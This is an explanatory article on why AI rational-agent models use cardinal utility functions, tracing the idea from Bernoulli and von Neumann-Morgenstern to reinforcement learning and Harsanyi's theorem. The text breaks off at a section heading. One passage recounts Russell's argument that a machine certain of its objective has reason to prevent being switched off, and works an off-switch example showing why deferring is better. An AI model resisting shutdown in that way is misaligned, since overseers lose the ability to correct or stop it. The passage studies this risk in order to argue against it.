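# Justifications for cardinal utility functions in rational agent models of artificial intelligence

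## What a cardinal utility function is

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a robot. AI researchers took the idea of a utility function from economics and based their usual definition of rationality on it. *Rational Decisions*, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song's slides for an AI course at Berkeley, states the standard principle that a rational agent should choose the action that maximises its expected utility, given what it knows.

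Suppose an agent has a utility of 10 for one outcome and 5 for another. The agent prefers the first outcome, but it is less clear whether the sizes of the numbers mean anything and, if they do, what makes them meaningful. For example, would utilities of 10 and 9 describe a different agent? Many economists have used only the ranking of outcomes, because that was all they needed to explain what consumers buy, but an agent that maximises average utility needs the sizes too.

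### Order and size

The definition of a utility function starts from a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and allows ties. The agent must be able to compare any two outcomes (completeness). If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it must also like C at least as much as A (transitivity). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who ranks a holiday in Amsterdam below one in Bangkok, and Bangkok below Cardiff. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement about which outcome is more desirable. Many economists mean only a disposition to choose, a meaning that is easier to apply to a program.

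Ordinal utilities are numbers that record only this order. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, or of −7, 0 and 0.1. Any increasing transformation of the numbers represents the order equally well, so their sizes have no meaning beyond the order. Doyle (1998) notes in *Rational Decision Making* that an option with twice the ordinal utility of another need not be twice as desirable.

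A cardinal utility function assigns numbers whose differences can be compared. The traveller might think Bangkok is almost as good as Cardiff and much better than Amsterdam, or might think it is barely better than Amsterdam. The ordering is the same in both cases, so only a cardinal function can distinguish them. If Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff.

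Only the zero and the unit of a cardinal scale are arbitrary. Replacing every utility u with au + b, where a is positive, preserves all the information in the scale. This is called a positive affine transformation. If a = 4 and b = 1, the traveller's utilities become 1, 4 and 5, and the steps between them are 3 and 1, still three to one. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zeros and different degrees, but the larger of two warmings is larger by the same factor on both scales. The ratio of two temperatures, however, depends on the scale, since the Celsius figures 20 and 10 become 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.

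The fact that 10 is twice 5 means nothing, because adding 5 to both gives 15 and 10, which describe the same agent. The gap of 5 means nothing either if these are the only two outcomes. Any two numbers in the right order are a positive affine transformation of any other two, so 10 and 9 would also describe the same agent. The size of a gap becomes meaningful only when there is a third outcome. Arbital's *Utility function*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, assigns a utility of 0 to having no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. Beyond their order, the only meaningful information in these numbers is that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% of the step from no ice cream to vanilla.

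The numbers are also not comparable between agents, because each agent's scale has its own zero and unit. Two travellers may both have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 for the three cities, while one regards Cardiff as a dream come true and the other regards it as, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the best of a bad lot". Adding one person's utility to another's therefore requires an assumption beyond cardinality.

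### Where order stops being enough

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth now in its third edition (2023), writes it as a list, so that [0.5: A, 0.5: C] is an even chance of A or C. Tickets and prizes need not come into it: any action with an uncertain result is a lottery in this sense. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the outcomes' utilities, with each utility weighted by its probability:

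EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₖu(oₖ)

Suppose two designers each score three outcomes for an agent, with C the worst, B in the middle and A the best. One designer assigns them 1, 2 and 3, and the other assigns 1, 2 and 100. Both scorings have the same order, so both agents choose A over B, B over C and A over C. An observer could never tell the agents apart by watching them choose among sure outcomes.

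Then someone offers each of them B for sure, or an even chance of A or C.

| Scoring of C, B, A | B for sure | Even chance of A or C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 | indifferent |
| 1, 2, 100 | 2 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5 | the gamble |

The agent with the 100 would give up a sure B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A were above 1 in 99. The other agent would do so only if the chance were above 1 in 2. A third agent, with scores of 1, 2.9 and 3 for C, B and A, would turn down the coin toss, even though its scores put the outcomes in the same order. The order of the outcomes therefore determines an agent's choices under certainty but not under risk, at least if the agent averages utilities.

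The same thing happens in the textbook's own exercises. In *One-Off Decisions*, Poole and Mackworth describe a delivery robot that may fall down some stairs on its way to collect mail. The short route carries a 20% chance of an accident and the long route 1%. The robot can wear pads, which slow it down but soften a fall. On a scale from 0 to 100, the short route with pads has a utility of 35 if the robot falls and 95 if it does not, for an average of 83. Without pads the figures are 3 and 100, for an average of 80.6. The long route averages below 80 with or without pads, so the robot should take the short route and wear the pads. If the designer had assigned 20 instead of 3 to the unpadded fall on the short route, it would still be the second worst of the eight outcomes, and the ranking would not change. But the unpadded trip would then average 84, and the robot should not wear the pads.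 The decision to wear pads therefore depends on a number that the ranking of outcomes barely constrains.

An agent needs more than the order of its utilities when it averages them, not whenever it faces uncertainty. An agent that judges each action by its worst possible result, a rule known as minimax in game-playing programs, needs only the order. Russell and Song illustrate this with two moves, one that can pay 0 or 40 and another that can pay 20 or 30. The worst cases are 0 and 20, so a cautious player picks the second move. Squaring the payoffs gives 0 and 1,600 for the first move and 400 and 900 for the second, and the cautious player still picks the second. A player who treats both results of a move as equally likely and averages them switches from the second move to the first, because the averages are 20 and 25 before squaring but 800 and 650 after it. Doyle calls the utility in the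 expected-utility formula cardinal because the formula adds the utilities of different outcomes together.

AI researchers do not always say when they move from ordinal to cardinal utility. For example, *Utility Engineering* (2025), a paper on the values of language models, introduces utility as unique up to monotonic transformations, which is the ordinal notion, and then discusses agents that maximise expected utility over lotteries. The two statements are compatible only if the lotteries restrict the permissible transformations. Under the ordinal notion alone, assigning three outcomes the utilities 1, 2, 3 is equivalent to assigning them 1, 2, 100.

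The step has practical consequences in the training of language models. Developers commonly show people two responses to a prompt, record which one they prefer, and tune the model on the results. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models and three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The other does slightly better on the remaining two, mostly in spelling and style, and each improvement is worth 0.2. A count of wins favours the second model by two to one. The paper proves that no training algorithm that uses only such comparisons can find the developer's most preferred model for every possible set of preferences and feasible models. The example involves no gambles, but averaging over prompts requires magnitudes just as averaging over chances does.

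### Outcomes that unfold over time

So far an outcome has been a single thing, such as a holiday or a fall. But many artificial agents act repeatedly, and for them the whole course of events matters. AI researchers describe this as a history, the sequence of observations and actions an agent has gone through. For example, in a short history, a cleaning robot observes a dirty floor, sweeps, observes a clean floor and returns to its dock. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition and defines preferences over histories and lotteries over histories. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) pairs actions with "percepts" in its notation, but the object is essentially the same.

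A reward is a number that an agent receives at each step and accumulates over time. If the robot gets −1 for every move and 10 for reaching its dock, a trip of three moves totals 7 and a trip of six moves totals 4. Designers often discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29 now.

Rewards and utilities are easy to confuse because both are numbers that an agent maximises. *Utilities and rationality*, from a University of Central Florida AI course, illustrates the difference with grades. Homework and midterm grades are the rewards, and the final grade is the utility. One way to get a utility from rewards is to add them up, with or without a discount. A designer could also assign a utility to each history directly. Someone who wants the floor swept once, and does not care about a second sweep, can assign 1 to every history that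 contains a sweep and 0 to the rest, whereas a reward of 1 per sweep would credit the robot for both sweeps. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops a general class of utility functions over histories.

The sizes of rewards matter even when nothing is uncertain. If the reward for reaching the dock is 10, the three-move trip totals 7, so the robot should prefer it to staying put, which totals 0. If the dock's reward is only 2, it is still the largest single reward available, but the trip totals −1 and the robot should not move. Because the agent adds its rewards, their order alone does not determine what it should do, though a ranking of whole histories would.

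### What the numbers represent, what fixes them, and why average them

The question "What makes a utility of 10 meaningful?" combines at least three questions, and people who disagree about cardinal utility are often answering different ones.

The numbers in a utility function might measure something an agent feels, such as satisfaction, or they might represent only its preferences. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) shows that concluding that numbers of the second kind must be ordinal requires an extra premise, that preferences only rank options. Someone may prefer hot chocolate to coffee more intensely than tea to herbal tea. If such comparisons are a real part of preference, a function that represents only preferences can still be cardinal. The numbers may also correspond to nothing inside the agent. Russell and Song point out that a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe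 is rational by their definition, though the program neither stores nor computes a utility. In that case, the utility function is an observer's description of what the program does.

Researchers use different kinds of evidence to assign the numbers in a utility function. For Poole and Mackworth's delivery robot, a utility of 35 means that the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with a 0.35 chance of the best outcome and a 0.65 chance of the worst. This method rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that suitably consistent choices among lotteries determine the numbers, except for the choice of zero and unit, provided that one writes the preferences in expected-utility form. Other researchers ask people how much they would pay for an improvement, or count how often they pick one option over another. Baccelli and Mongin keep open the possibility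 that preferences have intensities that no choice reveals.

An agent also needs a reason to maximise average utility. *Utilities*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas at Austin, asks why it should not use minimax instead. A quantity can have meaningful magnitudes and still be the wrong one to average. Dollars have meaningful magnitudes, but *Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that most people would rather have $1,000,000 than a coin toss for $2,000,000 or nothing, although the averages are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, distinguishes two kinds of argument for averaging utilities. Representation theorems show that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions already chooses as if it were maximising an average. Long-run arguments appeal to what happens over many repeated choices.

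The question about evidence is easily confused with the question of why an agent ought to maximise the average of the numbers. If the numbers come from an agent's choices among lotteries, and represent only those choices, then the way they are assigned guarantees that the agent maximises their average. An answer to the first question then looks like an answer to the second, but it is not obvious that it is one.

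The main positions each answer the three questions differently. On one view, utility measures welfare. On others, it summarises choices among gambles, or an agent needs it to avoid exploitation through losing trades. Utility has also been taken to be a sum of rewards over time, or strength of preference. Two further views are that it shows up in how often an agent chooses one option over another, and that it tracks long-run growth or reproductive success. The final position rejects all of these and holds that no single cardinal utility exists.

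## How economics supplied AI's definition of a rational agent

The idea of choosing by average utility is almost three centuries old, but the meaning of the numbers has changed several times. Daniel Bernoulli used them to measure how much money is worth to its owner, and many nineteenth-century writers used them to measure satisfaction. Economists then spent decades showing that they could do without these numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern brought them back in the 1940s to summarize choices among gambles, and AI researchers adopted this version for their own reasons.

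### From money to satisfaction

The earliest theory of gambling did not use utility. The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens argued in 1657 that a gamble is worth its average payoff. If one closed hand holds three shillings and the other seven, the right to pick a hand is worth five. *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (Moscati, 2023) reports that most scholars in the field accepted this rule between 1660 and 1710. In 1713, Nicolaus Bernoulli devised a dice game that had an infinite average payoff, but that no sensible person would pay much to play. Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728. In his version, a coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the prize is one écu if tails comes on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds half an écu to the average (1 × ½, 2 × ¼, 4 × ⅛), and there are infinitely many possible results, so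 the average payoff is infinite.

Nicolaus proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Cramer instead changed the value of the prizes, reasoning that people of good sense value money by the use they can make of it. He tried two versions. In one, all sums above 2²⁴ écus are equally good, which makes the game worth about 13 écus. In the other, the value of a sum is its square root. The average value of the game is then about 1.7, equal to the value of slightly less than 3 écus.

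Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, published the best-known version in 1738. He assumed that the value of an extra ducat is inversely proportional to the number of ducats a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. In his theory, average utility replaced average money as the guide to action. Someone with 100 ducats should therefore refuse an even chance of winning or losing 50, and should pay up to about 13 ducats to avoid such a bet.

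Bernoulli's formula needs a cardinal scale, and he had no evidence for one beyond a plausible assumption about money. In *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, Starmer (2000) gives this as part of the reason the theory found little favour with modern economists until the 1950s. Moscati, however, reports that most economists accepted expected utility, with some reservations, between the 1870s and the 1910s, and turned against it afterwards.

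For the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, "utility" was the pleasure an action produces minus the pain. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, describe Bentham's utility as a physical measure that one could in principle compute. In the 1870s, William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras made the maximisation of utility central to economics. Blume and Easley suggest that these economists worried little about whether anyone could measure utility because they wanted a theory of prices.

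### Economists do without the numbers

As Doyle (1992) explains in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, economists who wanted to explain everyday actions as the pursuit of pleasure had to invent rather exotic pleasures and pains. Vilfredo Pareto, and later John Hicks and Roy Allen in 1934, showed how to explain what consumers buy without them.

Suppose a shopper has 12 coins, bread costs 1 and wine costs 2, and her utility is the number of loaves times the number of bottles. She buys 6 loaves and 3 bottles, for a utility of 18. With 8 loaves and 2 bottles, or 4 of each, she would get only 16. If an economist cubes these utilities, the best basket scores 5,832 and the other two score 4,096, but she still buys the same basket. Her purchases depend on how she ranks the baskets, not on the numbers assigned to them.

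So economists stopped treating utility as an amount of pleasure and used it only to rank options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson, then a young American economist, wanted to free the theory of the consumer from "any vestigial traces of the utility concept". Expected utility theory also lost support, because averaging utilities requires their sizes as well as their order. Moscati finds few economists who still supported it by the early 1940s.

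In *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, Moscati (2012) argues that cardinal utility emerged during the shift to ordinal utility, and that popular histories are wrong to present it as the older doctrine. The concept grew out of a discussion, started by Pareto, about whether people can rank changes from one combination of goods to another as well as the combinations themselves. The debate peaked between 1934 and 1938. Samuelson did much to define cardinal utility and make it widely known, so he understood it unusually well when he began to attack its most famous application.

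### The letters of 1950

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944; second edition 1947), von Neumann and Morgenstern derived their utility function from conditions, or axioms, on preferences among lotteries, so they no longer needed to assume that it measured pleasure. American economists on both sides of the ensuing debate at first missed this change of meaning and took the new function to be interchangeable with the older one for sure outcomes.

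Samuelson was among the critics. According to Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, he wrote three papers against the axioms between mid-April and early May 1950. Moscati dates Samuelson's correspondence with the statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage and the economists Milton Friedman and Jacob Marschak from May to September 1950. By 1952, Samuelson was a resolute supporter of the axioms.

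*Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a blog post based on Moscati's article, reports that Samuelson originally considered expected utility a convenient approximation and found his correspondents' arguments against this view weak. Friedman and Savage had argued that because people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, the utility of money must be concave at some levels of wealth and convex at others. Samuelson was unimpressed and replied that Dostoyevsky had as much to teach about gambling as Pascal.

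One sentence in a letter from Savage persuaded him. Savage wrote that any sane person would prefer the second of two actions if they would never prefer the first action's result, whatever happened, and would prefer the second's result in some possible event.

This looks too weak to establish expected utility. An agent could score each gamble halfway between its average payoff and its worst payoff. When the results are sums of money, this agent obeys Savage's sentence. It also prefers a sure 4 coins (score 4) to an even chance of 10 coins or nothing (score 2.5). But if a fair coin is tossed first, and the agent gets the option it picked on heads and nothing on tails, the scores become 1 and 1.25, and the agent switches to the gamble. An agent that maximises expected utility would not switch, because the extra toss halves the difference in expected utility between the two options without reversing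 it.

Savage's principle rules out the switch only if the result of an event can itself be a lottery ticket. On heads, the agent gets either a ticket for the sure 4 or a ticket for the gamble, and on tails it gets nothing either way. It prefers the ticket for the sure 4, so it should still choose that one. The argument therefore depends on two further assumptions: that the principle applies to tickets as well as to final prizes, and that the agent cares only about the overall chances of each prize. Someone who rejects either assumption can accept Savage's principle and still reject expected utility.

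Savage changed his mind too, about why he believed the theory. Blume and Easley note that his early work with Friedman was explicitly descriptive, aiming to explain what people do. His book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) was explicitly normative, about how a reasonable person should choose. The sentence that converted Samuelson is also normative. It appeals to what a sane person would prefer, so a survey of gamblers could not refute it.

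The book also removed the need for probabilities that everyone agrees on, such as those in games of chance. Savage derived both utilities and probabilities from preferences among *acts*, each of which has a consequence in every possible state of the world. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads must think rain is more likely than not.

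In the process, economists lost Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where one can calculate the odds, and true uncertainty, where one cannot. Savage's agent treats the two alike. *Uncertainty goes mainstream*, a history of this episode, gives much of the credit for the theory's success to the Cowles Commission, a research group in Chicago that Marschak and later Tjalling Koopmans directed. Savage presented his work there in 1949, and Koopmans promoted it as a model of what axioms could do for economics. Savage described his aim as extending logic to cover uncertainty, and AI researchers later presented the theory in a similar way.

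The theory soon faced problems as a description of how people choose. Moscati (2017), in *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985*, describes how researchers were confident in the 1950s that they could measure people's utility of money, but became sceptical from the mid-1970s. AI researchers were beginning to argue for decision theory at about the same time.

### Why AI researchers wanted utilities

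Von Neumann helped to develop both modern decision theory and the digital computer, but most early AI researchers used the computer for logic. A typical program was given facts, permitted actions and a goal that was either achieved or not, and it searched for a sequence of actions that achieved it. One exception was a diagnostic program that Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett built in 1968 using probabilities and decision theory. But Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, recall that many researchers soon lost interest in such methods, partly because they thought the calculations were intractable and the mathematics was too limited to express human knowledge.

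Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, used a standard puzzle to argue for utilities. A hungry monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb on it to reach them. A logical planner can find this plan, but if there are four boxes, it finds four plans and has no way to choose among them. Feldman and Sproull assigned a value of 200 to being fed and subtracted 20 for climbing, 5 for eating, and an amount for walking and pushing that increased with distance. The planner could then pick the box with the highest total.

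They next supposed that some boxes were cardboard and would collapse. The nearest good box might be less reliable than one further away, so the monkey has to weigh effort against the chance of a meal. With their figures, the more distant box is better if its probability of being wooden is more than 0.11 higher. Like the delivery robot's decision to wear pads, this threshold depends on more than how the outcomes are ranked. If being fed were worth 400 and giving up were worth nothing, the threshold would fall to about 0.05.

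Feldman and Sproull called this "comparing the incomparable". Flying, for example, may be faster and safer than driving but more expensive, and a program without utilities needs a separate rule for every combination of such considerations. They also used utilities to decide how much planning was worthwhile, and whether to test a box before climbing on it. They needed the utility function to cover only the values within a particular problem. They took a high expected utility to mean a good average over many attempts, which does not guarantee a good result in any one. They did not try to derive the numbers from the monkey's choices, and the theorem they cited takes the utilities of the outcomes as known.

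*Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) discusses programs that give expert advice, for instance on medical diagnosis. By then researchers had more practical ways to represent uncertainty, such as belief networks, which are graphs that show which facts bear directly on which others, and influence diagrams, which add decisions and utilities to such graphs.

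A doctor cannot decide on treatment from probabilities alone. A 10% chance of a deadly disease may justify treatment when a 40% chance of a mild one does not. The doctor may also have to decide whether a further test is worth its cost. Such decisions depend on preferences and attitudes to risk, and Henrion and colleagues complained that traditional AI research had paid little attention to these. They did not want programs to imitate people's choices, because people make mistakes under uncertainty. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* used the term "normative expert systems" for programs based on decision theory, whose rules it presented as a gold standard from which even human experts often depart.

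Doyle objected that logic determines which conclusions follow from a set of beliefs, but not which ones are worth drawing. A great many conclusions follow from any set of beliefs, and most of them are useless. The only advice he could find in the purely logical approach was "If it's sound, do it!" An agent with limited time needs a standard for choosing among conclusions, and Doyle thought economics could supply it. Goals were not enough, because a goal marks some outcomes as desired without indicating their relative merits. But he also saw an advantage in goals, because a short list of them focuses an agent's attention, while nobody can write down a utility for every conceivable circumstance.

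An agent that weighs the benefit of further thinking against the delay it causes also needs more than a ranking of outcomes. If another minute of planning would improve a robot's route by 2 units of utility, but the delay would reduce utility by 3, the robot should stop planning. To work this out, it must compare the size of the gain with the size of the loss.

But these calculations also take time, and an agent can't deliberate forever about whether to deliberate. Stuart Russell, in work from 1997 that he updated in 2016, responded by changing what the designer optimises. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) lists his four notions of rationality. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility with every action. A "calculatively" rational agent would eventually find the best action, but perhaps too late, like a chess program that finds the winning move after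 its clock has run out. A boundedly rational agent, in Herbert Simon's sense, settles for an option that is good enough. Russell preferred the fourth notion, bounded optimality, in which the agent runs a program whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other program on the same machine. Utility is then used to judge the program as a whole rather than each choice. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi find bounded optimality the most attractive of the four but warn that it is often hard to attain.

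### How it became the textbook definition

Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, organised the field around rational agents and became its standard textbook. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) quotes the 2021 printing, which defines AI as the study of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". That definition does not mention utility, which comes in when agents are required to be rational. In the fourth edition, a rational agent picks the action that it expects to maximise its performance measure, given what it has observed and the knowledge its designer built in.

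The performance measure is how the designer scores the agent's behaviour, and the utility function is the agent's internal version of it. If the two agree, an agent that maximises its expected utility also does well by the designer's standard. Poole and Mackworth follow von Neumann and Morgenstern more closely. In their textbook, they start with conditions on preferences over lotteries, call an agent rational if it meets them, and only then derive the utilities.

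A separate line of research led to a similar objective. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a method for making a series of decisions when each one affects the choices available later. The value V of a situation s is the best total an agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward for taking action a, γ is the discount factor for future value, and P is the probability that the next situation will be s′. A typical use is stock control. Suppose a shopkeeper can order a crate today for 4 coins. With the crate, there is an 80% chance that tomorrow's position will be worth 10 coins, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. Without it, the chance is 20%. If γ is 0.9, ordering is worth −4 + 0.9 × 8 = 3.2 and not ordering is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the shopkeeper should order. In reinforcement learning, the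 agent usually doesn't know the probabilities in advance and learns from experience which actions bring the most reward.

The sum over s′ is an average weighted by probabilities, as in the formula for expected utility. But the shopkeeper's numbers are amounts of money, and nobody had to ask about preferences among lotteries to get them. (Whether every goal can take this form is the subject of the "reward hypothesis".)

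Naudé goes further and treats value functions, reward functions and loss functions as equivalent to utility functions. A program that labels photographs, for example, minimises its expected error, which is mathematically equivalent to maximising expected utility if utility is defined as the negative of the error. This equivalence does not show that the economists' reasons for cardinal utility apply to the program, since its designer may have picked the loss function because it was easy to optimise. Naudé's summary of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also omits the independence condition, listing only completeness, transitivity and continuity. Those three conditions can give lotteries a numerical ranking, but without independence the ranking need not come from averaging the utilities of the outcomes.

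### From advice to specification

Naudé quotes David Parkes and Michael Wellman's remark that AI researchers are trying to build a "synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. Experiments showing that people violate the theory's axioms count against it as a description of people, but they do little to undermine this project, because engineers can try to build machines that obey the axioms. In Naudé's view, artificial agents fit economic theory better than humans do, though they too have limited computing power. He also concludes that expected utility confines AI systems to "small worlds", narrow applications in which worries about their values are somewhat less urgent. This conclusion is about agents that work by maximising expected utility, so it offers little reassurance about a general-purpose agent built in some other way.

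Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with a person's preferences and show that a utility function can represent them if they are consistent enough. The designer of a machine can instead start with the function and derive the agent's preferences from it. A cardinal function then exists because the designer wrote it, but she still needs a reason to have the agent average its numbers. She also needs a reason to choose those numbers over others that would rank outcomes in the same order, and the theorem does not provide one.

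Doyle pointed out in 1992 that we regard people and animals as simply having preferences, while an artificial agent's preferences may be designed. They can differ from the designer's own by mistake, on purpose, or because the agent changes them with experience. The user and bystanders may have different preferences from both the agent and the designer.

When people used decision theory for advice, they could catch such mistakes. Henrion and colleagues report that practising decision analysts learned early not to give clients a list of expected utilities and tell them to pick the highest. The most valuable result was the client's better understanding of the problem, including which assumptions mattered most. A client who finds the recommendation absurd can question the utilities behind it, whereas an autonomous agent acts on them without this check.

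### Russell's revision

Russell came to think that this was a mistake in the definition. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he called it the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. He objected that people cannot write down everything they care about. A capable machine that is certain of an incomplete objective will sacrifice whatever its designers left out. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. The fourth edition of his textbook with Norvig (2020) therefore dropped the assumption that the machine knows its objective for certain.

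Russell proposed that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out unsure what they are and learn about them from what people do. This is still a theory of expected utility, but the machine averages over what its owner might want as well as over what might happen.

Suppose a robot assigns a 60% probability to an action being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% probability to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off has a utility of 0. If the robot waits and lets her decide, she will allow the action when it is worth 10 and switch the robot off otherwise, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot should therefore let her decide, provided that waiting does not lower the utility and she knows what the action is worth to her. If the robot were certain that the action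 was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting.

The revision requires more of the numbers than the old definition did, because each of the robot's two guesses about its owner is a separate utility function with its own arbitrary unit. If the robot measures the bad case as −20 instead of −10, waiting is still worth 6, but acting at once falls from 2 to −2. The argument for deferring to the owner survives any such change of unit. But when she is out of reach, the robot must either act or switch itself off, and the better choice depends on how it compares the strength of her wishes under the two guesses. The robot could learn which guess is right from her choices among lotteries, but those choices would not give it a common unit for the two guesses beforehand.

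## Utility read as a measure of welfare

The oldest justification for cardinal utility is that utility measures how well a person's life is going. If satisfaction comes in amounts, one improvement can be twice as large as another, even if nobody ever chooses between gambles. Utilitarians also add these amounts across people.

### Satisfaction as a quantity

Bentham understood utility in terms of pleasure and pain, and judged an act by adding up its good effects on each person and subtracting the bad ones. In *Mathematical psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine" that would continually record how intense a person's pleasure was. If it read 4 for an hour and 1 for the next two hours, the person's total pleasure over the three hours would be 6 units.

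Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase that a person can notice. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) points out that if these just-noticeable increases count equally for everyone, a sensitive person gains more welfare than an insensitive one from the same rise in income.

The best evidence for the view is probably the judgements people make all the time, rather than any instrument. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the example that a hundred dollars does you more good if you are on the breadline than if you are comfortably off. This compares two differences in one person's welfare, so a mere ranking cannot express it. People just as commonly judge that the money usually does more good for a poor person than for someone else who is rich. Anyone who thinks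 welfare is purely ordinal has to call both judgements meaningless, which is hard to believe. Both are rough, though, and neither settles whether the poor person gains five times as much or fifty.

Even if welfare comes in amounts, the outcome with the largest total is not necessarily the best. One could give extra weight to people who are badly off. Bentham assumed without argument that welfare should be added up, and according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, so did later utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick.

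### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi used preferences over lotteries to derive social welfare as a sum of utilities. He conceded that Pareto's followers had discredited the naive view of social welfare as a sum of utilities measured by intuition.

His aggregation theorem has three premises:

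- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms, so an expected-utility scale represents them.
- Society's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy the axioms too.
- Society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is indifferent between them.

Here "society" means whoever ranks outcomes from a moral or public point of view. Take any vNM utility functions u₁, …, uₙ for the people and U for society. The theorem is that there are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that

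U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

These premises allow some of the weights to be zero or negative, so a society that wanted Bob to suffer could satisfy them. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) therefore uses a stronger condition, under which society must also prefer a lottery that someone prefers and nobody opposes. The weights can then all be positive.

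Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example of dividing fruit between two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), so an apple has a utility of 0.6 for her. For Bob, a strawberry has a utility of 0.8. On society's scale, a banana each scores 1 and a coconut each scores 0. Suppose that giving one of them a banana and the other a coconut scores 0.5, whoever gets the banana. How good is it to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry?

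One possible allocation gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut. Ann is indifferent between the apple and a 60% chance of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way, so society must be indifferent too. This allocation therefore scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Now compare two ways of using a coin:

| | Heads | Tails | Society's score |
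|---|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann apple, Bob strawberry | both coconuts | half of the unknown score |
| Taking turns | Ann apple, Bob coconut | Ann coconut, Bob strawberry | (0.3 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.35 |

In both rows, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so neither prefers one row to the other. Society must therefore be indifferent too, which makes the unknown score 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, a weighted sum of the two utilities. The utilities are added because the score is averaged over the coin toss and society is required to ignore whether Ann and Bob are lucky together or separately.

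Someone who cares about equality may object to this requirement, since the first row never leaves one of them better off than the other. Others, such as Peter Diamond in 1967, reject the premise that society should obey the vNM axioms. Suppose there is one banana, and it would be equally good to give it to Ann or to Bob. Tossing a coin for it may seem better, because that is fairer, but an expected-utility maximiser must rank the toss equal to either outcome, since the toss's expected utility is the average of two equal numbers.

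The weights also depend on the scale we choose for each person's utility. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by 10, her weight must fall from 0.5 to 0.05 to keep society's ranking the same. To get from a weighted sum to Bentham's, which weights everyone equally, we must be able to compare Ann's welfare with Bob's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Everyone's utility must then depend on welfare in the same way.

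Harsanyi reached a similar result with an imaginary observer who is equally likely to turn out to be anyone in society. He assumed that she maximises expected utility, so she values the apple and the strawberry at the average of 0.6 and 0.8, again 0.7. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people in her position would instead make the worst place in society as good as possible, a rule known as maximin.

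### What the theorem adds up

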